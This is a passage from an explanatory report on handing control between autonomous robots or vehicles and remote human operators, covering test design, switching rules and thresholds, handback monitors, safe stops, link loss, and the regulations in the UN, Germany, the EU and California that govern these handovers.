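The test also has to restore the software's memory. If a developer puts the simulated car in the recorded position but restarts the software, the test can reveal problems caused by an unfamiliar position but not those caused by an outdated map or an old queue of actions. The developer also needs to record the software's internal state at the handback, then run the test once with that state restored and once after a clean restart. If only the run with the restored state fails, outdated memory is the likely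 cause.

A developer's choice of recordings can hide the worst cases. Tang and Zhi kept interventions only from runs that ended in success, which is sensible for teaching a policy what to do. A test collection chosen this way would leave out the handbacks that led to failure, so test collections should include every handback or a random sample.

A small collection also gives only weak assurance. If the software handles all of 60 randomly chosen handback states, it could still be unable to handle nearly 5% of such states, about the same share as in the worked example. Developers can create more cases by moving the recorded car 20 centimetres to one side or turning it by a few degrees. This tests states close to the recorded ones more thoroughly, but it will not produce a kind of situation in which no operator has yet handed back control.

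As a robot's autonomy improves, humans take over less often, so new recordings of handbacks become harder to collect. When Liu, Cheng and colleagues trained a robot to draw a mahjong tile, humans took over in seven of eight runs in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. If the remaining takeovers are also the more unusual ones, as Bainbridge's argument implies, old recordings become less representative. A new operator display or a change in training can also make them less representative by changing where operators release the controls. Developers therefore need to keep adding recordings of recent handbacks and repeat the tests after each major change.

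## Deciding when to switch and whether to stop first

Knowing which states the software can handle reduces risk only if control switches at the right moment. In human-initiated control the operator starts the switch, in robot-initiated control the software does, and in mixed-initiative control either can. Operators may step in late or never, and software reacts only to problems it can detect. If both can start a switch, their decisions about who should be in control may conflict.

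### Operators who never stepped in

*Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (Kawai, Lala and colleagues, 2024) describes an animated on-screen character that listens while someone talks about a topic such as a recent holiday. A remote operator could take over and speak through the character if the conversation was failing. In pilot experiments, the operators decided for themselves when to take over, and nearly half never did, even during long silences. Kawai and colleagues suggest that the operators had too little time to get used to the system, that interrupting felt impolite, or that some operators could not tell when the conversation needed help.

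They then had the software prompt the operator to take over when, for example, the speaker had been silent for more than four seconds or the character had given three stock replies in a row. Three groups of 20 people had eight-minute conversations, one group with the autonomous character, one with the prompted version, and one with a human who spoke through the character the whole time. People rated the prompted version higher than the autonomous one for empathy and interest, but not significantly higher for naturalness, satisfaction or timing. The operator took over a median of 4.5 times per session and spoke for about three seconds each time.

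The main experiment does not show that prompts overcome reluctance to step in, because the same operator handled every prompted session, knew its purpose and had instructions to respond. A remote driver is also unlikely to worry about politeness. But judging when to step in could easily be difficult with robots too, since a stuck car looks the same for the first few seconds as one that is waiting sensibly.

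### Efficiency against awareness

In *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025), Arie, Oron-Gilad and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University compared switches started by the operator with switches started by the robot. Participants guided a robot through a simulated office while doing a second task. Control alternated between teleoperation and a mode in which they only monitored the robot. Participants completed the task more efficiently and with less workload when the robot started the switches, but they had lower situational awareness than when they started the switches themselves.

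A likely reason is that people who decide when to switch have to keep following what the robot is doing. But participants rated their own awareness, and people who feel in charge may only feel better informed. If the effect is real, a robot that decides when to switch tends to hand control to someone who knows less about the scene, so its request needs to include more explanation.

### The Birmingham experiments

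Manolis Chiou and colleagues at the University of Birmingham have compared ways of switching in a series of experiments. Participants sat at a screen and either drove a wheeled robot with a joystick or clicked on a map and let the software drive there. The researchers sometimes added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made the autonomy worse, and sometimes distracted the operator with a puzzle about rotated shapes. Ideally, control would pass to whichever side was not impaired.

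Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, had 23 people drive through a simulated maze in three ways.

| Control | Average time | Collisions per run | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 430 seconds | 2.43 | 47.8 |
| Autonomy only | 484 seconds | 0.61 | 35.2 |
| Operator switches between them | 414 seconds | 0.57 | 41.4 |

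Operators who could switch were the fastest and had about as few collisions as the autonomy. They reported more workload than with autonomy alone, so deciding when to switch seems to have taken some effort.

Seven months later, 16 of the same people returned to drive in the same maze with software that could start a switch. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) report in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* that they needed an average of 392 seconds when only the software could switch and 374 seconds when either they or the software could, compared with 419 seconds when they had done all the switching themselves. Because those runs came first, practice could explain part of the improvement.

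A later experiment supports that suspicion. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2023) assigned ten people to human-initiated and ten to mixed-initiative control, and each person drove the same course five times. Both groups took about 291 seconds on the first run and about 281 on the fifth, with no significant difference between the groups. An expert took about 272 seconds, so the participants still had room to improve after more than an hour. Practice saved about ten seconds, less than the 45 seconds that separated the two methods in the earlier maze, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the courses and the training differed.

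How often control switches may matter more than when, because every switch is a handover. In the maze, operators who did all the switching changed control 10.4 times per run, while the software changed it 3.1 times when it alone decided. People who switched often under one arrangement also switched often under the other, and they performed no better than people who switched less. Much of the switching was therefore probably habit. If each switch carries some risk, letting operators switch freely can add risk without improving the work.

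### When human and robot keep taking control from each other

If both the operator and the robot may take control at any time, they can keep overriding each other. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin found this when 12 people drove a real robot through part of a university building to look for stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims. Runs took 366 seconds with the joystick alone, 328 when only the operator could switch modes, and 350 when either side could (mixed initiative). Only the difference between the first two was statistically significant.

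Under mixed initiative, the average number of switches per run rose from 9.1 to 15.1. The software compared the robot's progress with a route planner's estimate and took over when progress was poor. An operator who drove closer to a hazard sign to read it made poor progress by this measure, so the software took control, and the operator then took it back to finish looking. After each switch the software waited a couple of seconds before it could start another, but the conflicts continued, probably because the operators' detours lasted longer than the wait. Runs in which the software switched more often took longer (correlation 0.68). The conflicts may have slowed the operators down, or slower operators may have triggered more switches.

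Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, gave the software two more kinds of information. A webcam tracked the operator's head to estimate whether they were looking at the screen, and an algorithm inferred from the robot's movements where the operator was trying to go. The software then applied its rules in order of importance:

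1. If the operator is looking away and the autonomy is driving, the autonomy keeps control.
2. If the operator is looking away while driving, the autonomy takes over if the robot is moving or the operator does not appear to be exploring.
3. If the operator appears to be exploring, the operator keeps control.
4. In all other cases, control changes only if progress is poor and the robot is not reversing.

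Thirteen people drove a simulated robot with the old rules and with the new ones.

| Average per run | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts noted by the experimenters | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Conflicts reported by participants | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| All switches | 28.2 | 16.4 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |

The paper reports a p-value of 0.23 for the collisions, which would mean the difference could easily be due to chance. But the test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.023, so 0.23 is probably a misprint. Participants blamed most of the collisions on the conflicts, which is plausible in narrow spaces, where an operator may lose control halfway through a turn. Even so, nearly five conflicts per run remained, which a remote driver on a road could hardly accept.

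Requiring consent would prevent the loop, because neither side could change who has control unless the other agreed. But an operator who has fainted or lost connection cannot agree. A practical compromise is to let the software override an active operator only to brake, and to require consent for everything else.

### Thresholds and minimum times

Most switching rules compare a number with a threshold. In the Birmingham software, the number starts as the error *e*, the speed that the planner expects minus the robot's actual speed. Because single readings are noisy, the software smooths them:

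*E*new = 0.06 × *e* + 0.94 × *E*old

If a robot that has been driving normally suddenly stops, *e* jumps to its maximum of 0.1 metres per second, and *E* rises towards the same value, passing a threshold of 0.07 after 20 readings. More smoothing would reduce false switches but delay necessary ones.

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin chose the smoothing and threshold that best reproduced operators' own switches in the 2016 experiment. The resulting rule still switched far too often in a pilot. They replaced it with graded categories of error and made an exception for reversing, because a robot that backs away from its goal may be getting out of a corner.

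Here, "risk" means the software's estimate of the probability that it will fail. A single risk threshold causes trouble whenever the estimate hovers around it. A more stable rule has three parts, illustrated here with made-up figures.

1. Takeover threshold: the software requests a takeover when the risk rises above 30%.
2. Handback threshold: the software accepts control again only when the risk has fallen below 10%.
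3. Minimum time: after a takeover, the operator keeps control for at least 15 seconds.

The gap between the two thresholds is called hysteresis. Thermostats also use it to keep the heating from switching on and off repeatedly around the target temperature. Suppose the estimated risk changes from one second to the next as follows.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
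| Risk | 28% | 31% | 29% | 32% | 28% | 33% | 22% | 12% | 9% | 6% |
| In control, one threshold at 30% | Robot | Human | Robot | Human | Robot | Human | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| In control, thresholds at 30% and 10% | Robot | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human | Robot | Robot |

Using two thresholds instead of one reduces the number of control changes from six within six seconds to two. But the operator still has control for only seven seconds, which may be too short to understand the scene. Setting a minimum time before control can change again prevents this. Designers should base that minimum on how long people need to gain steady control (up to 40 seconds in cars), not on how noisy the sensors are, and it must never delay an emergency stop.

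The threshold for handing control back to the software should be stricter than the threshold for operator takeover. If the software accepts control too early and fails again, the operator has to take over again, so one wrong decision adds two handovers. But a very strict threshold keeps the operator driving over a delayed link for longer.

Robot-learning researchers arrived at similar rules while trying to reduce the work of human supervisors. SafeDAgger, a variant of the DAgger training method, switched control to the human whenever it predicted that the robot's action would differ too much from the human's, and switched back as soon as it no longer did. In 2021, Ryan Hoque and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced LazyDAgger, which kept the human in control until the robot's proposed actions were much closer to the human's than SafeDAgger required. LazyDAgger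 averaged 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger across three simulated tasks.

ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues presented later that year, requests human help when a situation is novel or risky. A situation counts as novel if the outputs of several separately trained copies of the policy differ enough, and as risky if the estimated chance of completing the task is low. The robot takes control back only when its proposed action is close to the human's and the estimated risk has dropped below a stricter limit. Designers set the thresholds based on the share of time they want human help. This makes staffing easier to plan, but a fixed share can't guarantee safety if the robot enters a harder environment.

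Newer methods try to improve the measure used to decide when to switch. Copies of a policy may disagree because there are two good ways around a box, even when the robot is not in trouble. Diff-DAgger (2024) avoids this problem by measuring how poorly the current situation fits what a single policy learned in training. Tang and Zhi's software also checks the policy's proposed movements before handing control back to it. The software's timing was much worse without this check, which supports a demanding test before control returns to the policy.

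### The Simplex architecture and the way back

Some takeovers don't need a human. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system, with a simple controller that engineers can prove safe as a backup. A decision module switches to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe.

Suppose a delivery robot has a top speed of 2 metres per second and its backup controller brakes at 2 metres per second squared. From top speed, it needs

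2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre

to stop. If the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check. The backup therefore has to take over at top speed whenever an obstacle is less than 1.2 metres ahead. Engineers do not have to prove anything about the complex controller, because the backup can stop the robot in time whatever that controller commands.

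This proof covers only the switch to the backup. Suppose the robot has stopped 10 centimetres from a wall. Its braking distance is now zero, so the same test would immediately return control to the complex controller. If that controller still commanded the robot to drive forwards, the backup would brake again and again, and the robot would creep towards the wall in short jerks, never hitting it or making useful progress.

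To justify a rule for switching back, designers have to prove that the complex controller can run for a useful time before the backup has to intervene again. To run for one second at top speed, the robot needs at least 1.2 + 2 = 3.2 metres of clear space ahead. The designers also have to show that the robot can be brought to a position with enough clear space. A backup that can only brake can't do this, so either the backup must also be able to reverse and turn, or a human must move the robot. SOTER, a programming framework that Ankush Desai and colleagues published in 2019, requires designers to establish both conditions before it allows automatic switching back.

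A human operator can also invalidate the original proof. If the operator leaves the delivery robot on wet grass, where it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop instead of 1. A backup that takes over 1.2 metres from an obstacle would hit it. Before the operator hands back control, the system has to check that both the main software and the backup can work in the new place.

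### A monitor for handbacks

A handback monitor runs such checks when the operator offers to return control. It may test whether the position estimate is reliable, whether the gripper holds the expected object and whether the scene resembles the validated states. It can also compare the software's proposed commands with the operator's actions, as LazyDAgger does. This comparison is least informative when the robot is standing still, because the software and the operator may agree only that it should not move at that moment.

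Suppose 50 of 1,000 handbacks would start outside the validated states. The monitor detects 90% of these and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others.

| State at handback | Monitor blocks | Monitor allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the validated states | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Inside the validated states | About 48 | About 902 | 950 |

The share of bad states among the handbacks that go ahead falls from 5% to about 0.6%. The earlier made-up example used failure rates of 20% outside the validated states and 0.1% inside them. At those rates, failures would fall from about 11 to about 2. This assumes that the operator moves the robot to a suitable state after each blocked handback.

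But more than half of the 93 alarms are false, and operators who notice this may stop taking alarms seriously and just press the button again. If the monitor's errors vary randomly from one attempt to the next, a second attempt from the same state would let through another 4 or 5 of the 45 bad handbacks, almost doubling the misses. The monitor should display the reason for each alarm, such as "left wheels outside the lane", and require the state to change before it checks again.

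Stricter settings catch more bad states but also raise more false alarms. A monitor with 98% detection and 20% false alarms would miss only one of the 50 bad states, but it would also block 190 good handbacks. The share of alarms that are false also rises when operators make fewer mistakes. If operators left only 10 of 1,000 robots in a bad state, the original monitor would catch 9 and still raise about 50 false alarms, so only about 15% of its alarms would be justified.

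The 90% is uncertain. If a developer tested the monitor on 50 bad states and it detected 45, the true detection rate could be from 78% to 97%, at 95% confidence. The rate could be lower still for kinds of bad states the test did not include. A monitor trained on the same recordings as the policy is especially likely to miss situations that are not in those recordings.

### What a stop can and cannot do

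A false alarm does little harm if the robot is standing still, which is one reason to stop before a handover. Stopping before a takeover also gives the operator time to look around. Before a handback, a stop lets the software update its estimates and run its checks while the operator is still available. It also removes most of the danger of a swerve or a sudden jump in the controls.

Stopping does not by itself make the operator aware of the robot's surroundings, however. In most of Tesla's crashes under remote driving, the car was already stopped or stuck when the operator took over, and Graf's participants could not answer most questions about a scene even after unlimited time to look. An interface could keep the controls locked until the operator has viewed every camera and marked the nearest obstacle on each side. This would take longer, and a hurried operator could still click through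 it, but the marks would show whether the operator had seen those obstacles.

Some robots cannot simply stop, and when a robot can, stopping may also endanger others. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and during the San Francisco power failure a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance. If a car can still drive, it may be better for it to continue slowly to the shoulder before asking for help.

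| Robot | Closest thing to a stop | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circling at a safe height | Needs a working engine, fuel and free airspace |
| Multirotor drone | Hovering or landing | Hovering drains the battery, and the ground below may be unsafe |
| Two-legged or two-wheeled balancing robot | Balancing on the spot, or lowering itself to the ground | Falls if its motors or balance software fail |
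| Arm holding a load | Locking the joints with brakes | The grip may fail, and a person may be trapped |

A balancing robot has to keep adjusting its balance even to stand still. If its balance software fails, no operator can understand the scene and take over before it falls. The robot needs an automatic backup that lowers it to the ground, but a fall may still injure someone nearby.

An arm can hold still on its brakes, but restarting it takes care. If it holds a 5-kilogram part 0.8 metres from its shoulder, the part alone produces a torque of

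5 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 39 newton metres

at that joint. If the brakes release before the new controller supplies this torque, the arm drops. And if the arm has pinned someone against a bench, locking it in place keeps them trapped. The safe response then is to release the pressure, even if this means dropping the part.

### When the operator's link fails

If the operator's link fails during teleoperation, a monitor cannot block the return to software control, because nobody else can drive the robot. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin name lost communication as an important reason to let software take control on its own initiative, but their experiments did not test this case. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin suggest that the robot could then return to base or continue its task.

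The progress-based rule would be a poor way to detect a lost link. If the link fails while the robot is following a command to drive forwards, the robot may continue at the speed the planner expects, so the error stays near zero. The robot needs a separate timer that restarts with every message from the operator and triggers the takeover when it runs out.

Suppose messages arrive every 0.05 seconds and the network loses 1% of them at random. A robot that reacts to two missing messages in a row would raise a false alarm about every 8 minutes of teleoperation. If it waited for three, false alarms would be about 14 hours apart, and a car at 10 mph would travel about 0.7 metres in the 0.15 seconds it waits. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so designers need measurements from the actual routes. The robot also has to check the timestamps of the video frames that the operator sees.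 Otherwise, an operator looking at a frozen picture could keep sending commands over a link that appears to be working.

What the software should do next depends on why the human was driving. An inspection robot whose operator took over to look at something can reasonably drive back along its path to the last place with a good signal. A car whose operator took over because the software was stuck should use the simplest safe response available, which is usually a controlled stop. If it resumed its trip, the software would have to handle the same problem it had already failed to solve. An aircraft needs a planned route and enough working equipment to fly it, which the drone near Nogales no longer had.

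When the link returns, control should stay with the software until the operator has looked at the scene and asked to take over. If reconnection restored the operator's control automatically, a link that failed every few seconds would cause two handovers per failure. Requiring a minimum period of stable connection, for example ten seconds, would prevent this. If the robot has stopped somewhere dangerous, such as on a railway crossing, ten seconds may be too long, and the operator needs a way to skip the wait.

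## What laws and standards require at a handover

Designers can choose thresholds, waiting times and checks only where no rule fixes them. Regulators have written separate rules for drivers inside automated cars, remote drivers, mobile machines, and pilots who pass an aircraft between ground stations. Each set of rules covers only part of the handover from autonomy to a remote operator and back.

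### Which rules bind

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane and speed on motorways while the driver does something else. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, and the UN treaty record lists 57 parties (United Nations, 2020).

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. One of them, Regulation 185, is still a draft. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received the text on 28 July. The regulation will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of the notice, so it cannot be adopted before late January 2027.

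Germany has a law specifically on remote driving, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge*, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2025). It took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. Until the end of 2026, companies can use an older exemption instead.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). At the federal level, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in March that he would soon introduce a bill on remote staff. The announcement has no legal force, but the bill would set standards for remote staff's location, qualifications and connection latency, and require companies to report on the staff's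 work.

| Rules | What they cover | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Handovers between a car and the driver inside it | Binding in countries that apply it |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving in general | Draft until at least late January 2027 |
| German ordinance | Remote driving | Binding until 30 November 2030 |
| California's DMV rules | Testing and commercial use of automated vehicles | Binding, with some parts phased in |
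| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines, among much else | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| Rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Transfers between remote pilot stations | Standards bind member states unless they declare a difference; manuals are guidance |

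### Notice and proof of readiness

Under Regulation 157, a car issues a "transition demand" when it needs the driver to take over. According to the regulation's introduction, which MarkLines reproduces, the car must switch off any film or game on its own displays at that moment. If the driver does not respond, the car must stop by itself, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. A severe failure can justify an earlier stop.

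These requirements address the out-of-the-loop problem. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in cars, but it can be too short for a driver to regain steady control. A car also covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds at 130 km/h, the maximum speed allowed under an amendment that took effect in January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021).

The Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales used a different criterion in their joint recommendations on self-driving cars. They discuss a clear signal that reaches several senses and enough time for the driver to gain situational awareness. This comes closer to what makes a takeover safe, but a regulator can't test awareness as easily as it can time 10 seconds.

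Germany's ordinance sets no notice period for remote drivers. Instead, remote driving may begin only when seven conditions hold:

- The system has completed a self-diagnosis without any safety-relevant fault.
- The data links and the data recorder work.
- The vehicle is in its approved area or on private premises.
- The control station works.
- The operator has logged in and proved their identity.
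- The operator has confirmed that they are ready.
- The control station has established that the operator is fit to drive.

The last condition requires the operator to be present and attentive and to have passed a breath alcohol test before the shift. If the operator leaves the seat during the drive, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop. If the operator stops paying attention, the station first warns the operator, and the vehicle stops if the operator does not react.

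These checks should catch an absent, drunk or drowsy operator, but not an alert one who has misunderstood the scene. Graf's experiment with the takeover button showed that confirming readiness is weak evidence of awareness. The ordinance sets no minimum viewing time and requires no check that the operator has noticed nearby obstacles. It does reduce the time pressure, because the vehicle runs its full diagnosis at a standstill, so remote driving will normally start with the vehicle stopped.

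The ordinance also requires remote drivers to be at least 21, to have held a suitable European licence for three years and to work for the vehicle's registered keeper. Both they and their control station must be in Germany. Their training must cover latency, situational awareness, and how to take over and hand back control. The keeper must check their skills regularly, on real drives or in a simulator, which addresses Bainbridge's concern about lack of practice.

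DGITM (2024), a paper from the French transport ministry, states that in France only an authorised person with a licence for the vehicle's category may carry out "remote intervention", the French legal term for remote support. It adds that the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles contain safety requirements for remote intervention.

The EU Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless tractors, to give a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of their operation and surroundings, and to alert the supervisor to present or impending danger. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position, and only while its protective devices are working and the supervisor can see its working area. These rules reduce the risk of acting on a partial view, though a supervisor can still misread an accurate one.

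### Transfer of authority

Germany's ordinance makes the remote operator the legal driver for as long as they control the vehicle or are obliged to. An operator who gives up control too early therefore remains responsible for the vehicle. The operator may not drive two vehicles at the same time, but the ordinance does not limit how quickly they may switch from one to the next.

The ordinance also prevents two people from steering at once. If the plan allows someone in the car to take over, their use of the wheel or pedals must switch off remote control. If the car carries only passengers, its design must prevent them from interfering through those controls. Passengers still have an emergency switch that brings the car to a safe stop.

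Under ISO 10218:2025, while someone controls an industrial robot from a hand-held device, no other source may start it moving. This rule, which engineers call single point of control, protects a technician within the robot's reach from a colleague or program that starts the robot from elsewhere.

Under ICAO's guidance, only one remote pilot station may control an aircraft at a time, and the crews should coordinate the transfer. The one-station limit alone would not have prevented the Nogales crash, so the coordination has to include comparing the two stations' settings.

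The draft of Regulation 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one of them, remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a summary of a proposal to define the others in the next version. The working group could not agree on definitions, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance to fill the gap. That guidance would define "remote intervention" as help with decisions while the software continues to perform the whole driving task, which is remote assistance. It does not explain how control should pass to a company's staff if they steer the car remotely.

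### If nobody responds or the link fails

All the road rules rely on the vehicle stopping if a handover fails. Under Regulation 157, a car whose driver ignores the transition demand slows down and stops with its hazard lights on. The driver can use the automation again only after restarting the car, so the car cannot repeatedly issue a demand, stop and set off again.

A remotely driven car in Germany must detect by itself when it loses a necessary data link, when a system it needs for driving fails, and when it reaches the edge of its approved area. After a link loss or system failure, it must reach a safe stop without the operator. At the edge of the area, the operator may stop it instead. Remote driving may resume only after someone has identified and removed the cause of the stop.

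This prevents repeated switching over an unreliable link, but it could also strand a car in a tunnel where the signal does not come back. The only solution the ordinance allows is for someone to reach the car, get in and drive it.

The UN guidance on safe stops is less specific. According to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the new rules determine when a vehicle needs to reach a safe stop, but not how or where it stops. The vehicle should be stationary with its parking brake on. The rules leave room for a car to pull onto the shoulder where there is one, but two approved cars could also stop in very different places after the same failure.

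### Conditions for handback

The rules give far less attention to the return to autonomy, except where the human sits in the car.

| Rules | Before a human takes control | Before the software resumes |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | A warning, normally at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop | The driver switches it on, and the car checks itself, the driver and the road |
| German ordinance | Seven conditions | No conditions |
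| EU Machinery Regulation | The supervisor can see the working area, and protective devices work | The same conditions for a remote start |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Only one source can start the robot | Choosing automatic mode does not by itself start the robot |
| ICAO guidance | Crews coordinate between stations | Outside the guidance on station transfers |

Regulation 157 comes closest to requiring a proper handback check. The driver must be belted in and available, the system must have passed a self-check, the data recorder must work, and the car must be on a suitable road in conditions the system can handle. A similar rule for remote driving would have blocked a handback on the grassy slope in Houston. Regulation 157 also requires the human to remain available after the software takes control, in case the handback fails.

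When remote driving ends as planned, Germany's ordinance requires only signals to any passengers. It does not cover a handback to software because it does not assume that the car can drive itself. heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads* gives the example of a Berlin car-sharing service that will deliver rental cars to customers' doors, where the customer takes the wheel. A company that combined remote driving with autonomy would find no procedure in the ordinance for switching back safely.

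Neither the German ordinance nor Regulation 157 requires developers to collect the states in which remote operators hand vehicles back to autonomy and use them as starting points for tests. German authorities must check the safe stop under real conditions in the approved area, but this check covers the exit from remote driving, not a return to autonomy.

Regulation 185 could lead to such tests indirectly. Japan's representative explained to the UN forum that it relies less on fixed tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in service, and a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). An authority that reads a safety case could ask how the software copes after an operator has moved the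 car, but it would have to know to ask.

The United States is outside the treaty system behind Regulation 185, but it takes part in a parallel system with its own global text. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the US representative announced plans to publish that text for public comment, and that China's representative described a national rule with more detailed requirements. Countries could therefore add their own handback tests.

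### What companies have to record

Regulation 157 requires a car to record when the automation switches on or off and when it issues a transition demand. An investigator can then establish whether the automation or a person was driving during a crash, and how recently control had switched between them.

Germany requires much more for remote driving. Vehicles must store the start and end of each remote drive, the operator's identity, speed, position, incoming commands and latency. For crashes, near misses, faults, safe stops and takeovers by someone in the car, the recording covers the 10 seconds before and the 10 seconds after the event. The vehicle's keeper must send these recordings to the Federal Motor Transport Authority without delay.

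The 20-second recording is not required when remote driving starts or ends routinely. The log would record when an operator released the controls, but not the movements around that moment unless something went wrong. It would help explain a crash soon after a handback, but would be a poor source of starting states for tests.

California used to require companies to report every deactivation of the autonomy during testing, including precautionary ones. The new rules replace these "disengagement" reports with reports of system failures that required a test driver to take over. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), companies had argued that the old requirement led to burdensome reports of routine events, and the department agreed that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety.

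The DMV's objection to disengagement reports is reasonable, because a cautious company could report more disengagements than a reckless one. But dropping the reports also removes the count of routine takeovers. The new rules require companies to report the miles their vehicles travel, so an analyst can calculate crashes per mile but not crashes per takeover.

Remote driving may appear in another category, "vehicle immobilization", which covers driverless vehicles that need manual intervention. The DMV's definition includes cases where a human driver moves a vehicle that has manual controls, and cases where a remote driver supports a vehicle that has none. It is less clear how a company should classify a car that has a steering wheel but that somebody drives remotely, as Tesla's operators do.

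California also adopted the SAE definitions of "remote driver" and "remote assistant" after companies objected that its draft did not match industry standards. Shared definitions make reports easier to compare, but these ones do not clearly separate advice from driving, so the law has the same ambiguity.

### The dispute over binding limits and disclosure

Markey's main argument for binding limits is that companies now decide for themselves how much latency is safe, and they have reached different answers. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, made a similar argument about a draft of the EU's approval rules, saying that regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers should have to prove they meet it.

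Germany shows what a binding latency limit can look like. The delay of the video plus the delay of the commands may total 0.2 seconds. If the total is higher, the operator has to slow down until the car travels no further during the delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds at its original speed:

permitted speed = original speed × 0.2 / total latency

At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.78 metres in 0.2 seconds. If the latency rises to 0.25 seconds, the permitted speed falls to 40 km/h. At 0.38 seconds, the sum of the two delays Motional reported for its remote assistance, the permitted speed would be 26 km/h. The ordinance also caps remote driving at 80 km/h whatever the latency.

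The formula keeps constant the distance the car travels during the delay, but operators' overcorrections may grow with the delay, so slowing the car may not make it as easy to steer as it would be with less delay. If the latency is still too high when the car reaches the permitted speed, the ordinance requires the system to calculate a new limit from that lower speed, which may be a further safeguard or a drafting oddity. Read literally, this rule would reduce the limit from 50 to 40, then to 32 and 26 km/h at a constant latency of 0.25 seconds, until the car was barely moving.

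The VDA, the German carmakers' association, supported a law on remote driving but opposed prescribing particular technologies, according to the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026). It also asked for looser requirements for remote drivers and for approval of whole vehicle types. The final ordinance still requires approval for each vehicle, although one application can cover identical vehicles.

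Performance-based rules make the most sense where the technology changes quickly or the evidence is thin. A required camera layout could soon be obsolete. A strict latency limit for remote assistance would be hard to justify now, because nobody has established what delay is dangerous. A limit for remote driving is much easier to justify, because every correction passes through the link.

A rule can bind companies without dictating their technology. Germany's latency limit, for example, does not prescribe a network or a compression method. A staffing rule could similarly set a maximum waiting time and require companies to take cars off the road before waits exceed it. Companies could comply with more staff or with software that needs less help. This would address the danger of long waits more directly than a fixed staffing ratio. One agent per 40 cars would have been little protection in the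 San Francisco power failure, when hundreds of cars needed help at once.

Reporting is harder to leave to the companies because they have a commercial interest in secrecy. Competitors and investors can tell from the number of interventions how far a company's software still depends on people. Industry bodies have also sought changes to the UN rules on in-service reporting. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a December 2025 proposal on confidentiality from two of them, CLEPA and OICA.

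Companies can fairly object that raw totals are misleading. Waymo's cars send requests for help even when they could proceed, so publishing only the number of requests would penalise caution and might encourage developers to make cars send fewer. The remedy is to report requests, answers that changed what the car did, takeovers, handbacks, minutes under remote control, and the crashes during and shortly after each.

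Some of that detail can stay confidential and still be available to regulators. In Germany, the transport authority may give universities and other research bodies data that do not identify individuals, and people with legal claims after a crash can demand the records they need. The keeper must also commission an independent study of how remote driving affects traffic safety and the operators themselves, with interim reports every year and a final report after three. California relies more on enforcement. Its DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, area or speed, and since July 2026 police have been able to issue notices of alleged traffic violations, which manufacturers must answer within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech. Those powers help after a visible failure, but to find unsafe handovers earlier, regulators need records of the ones that ended without a crash.
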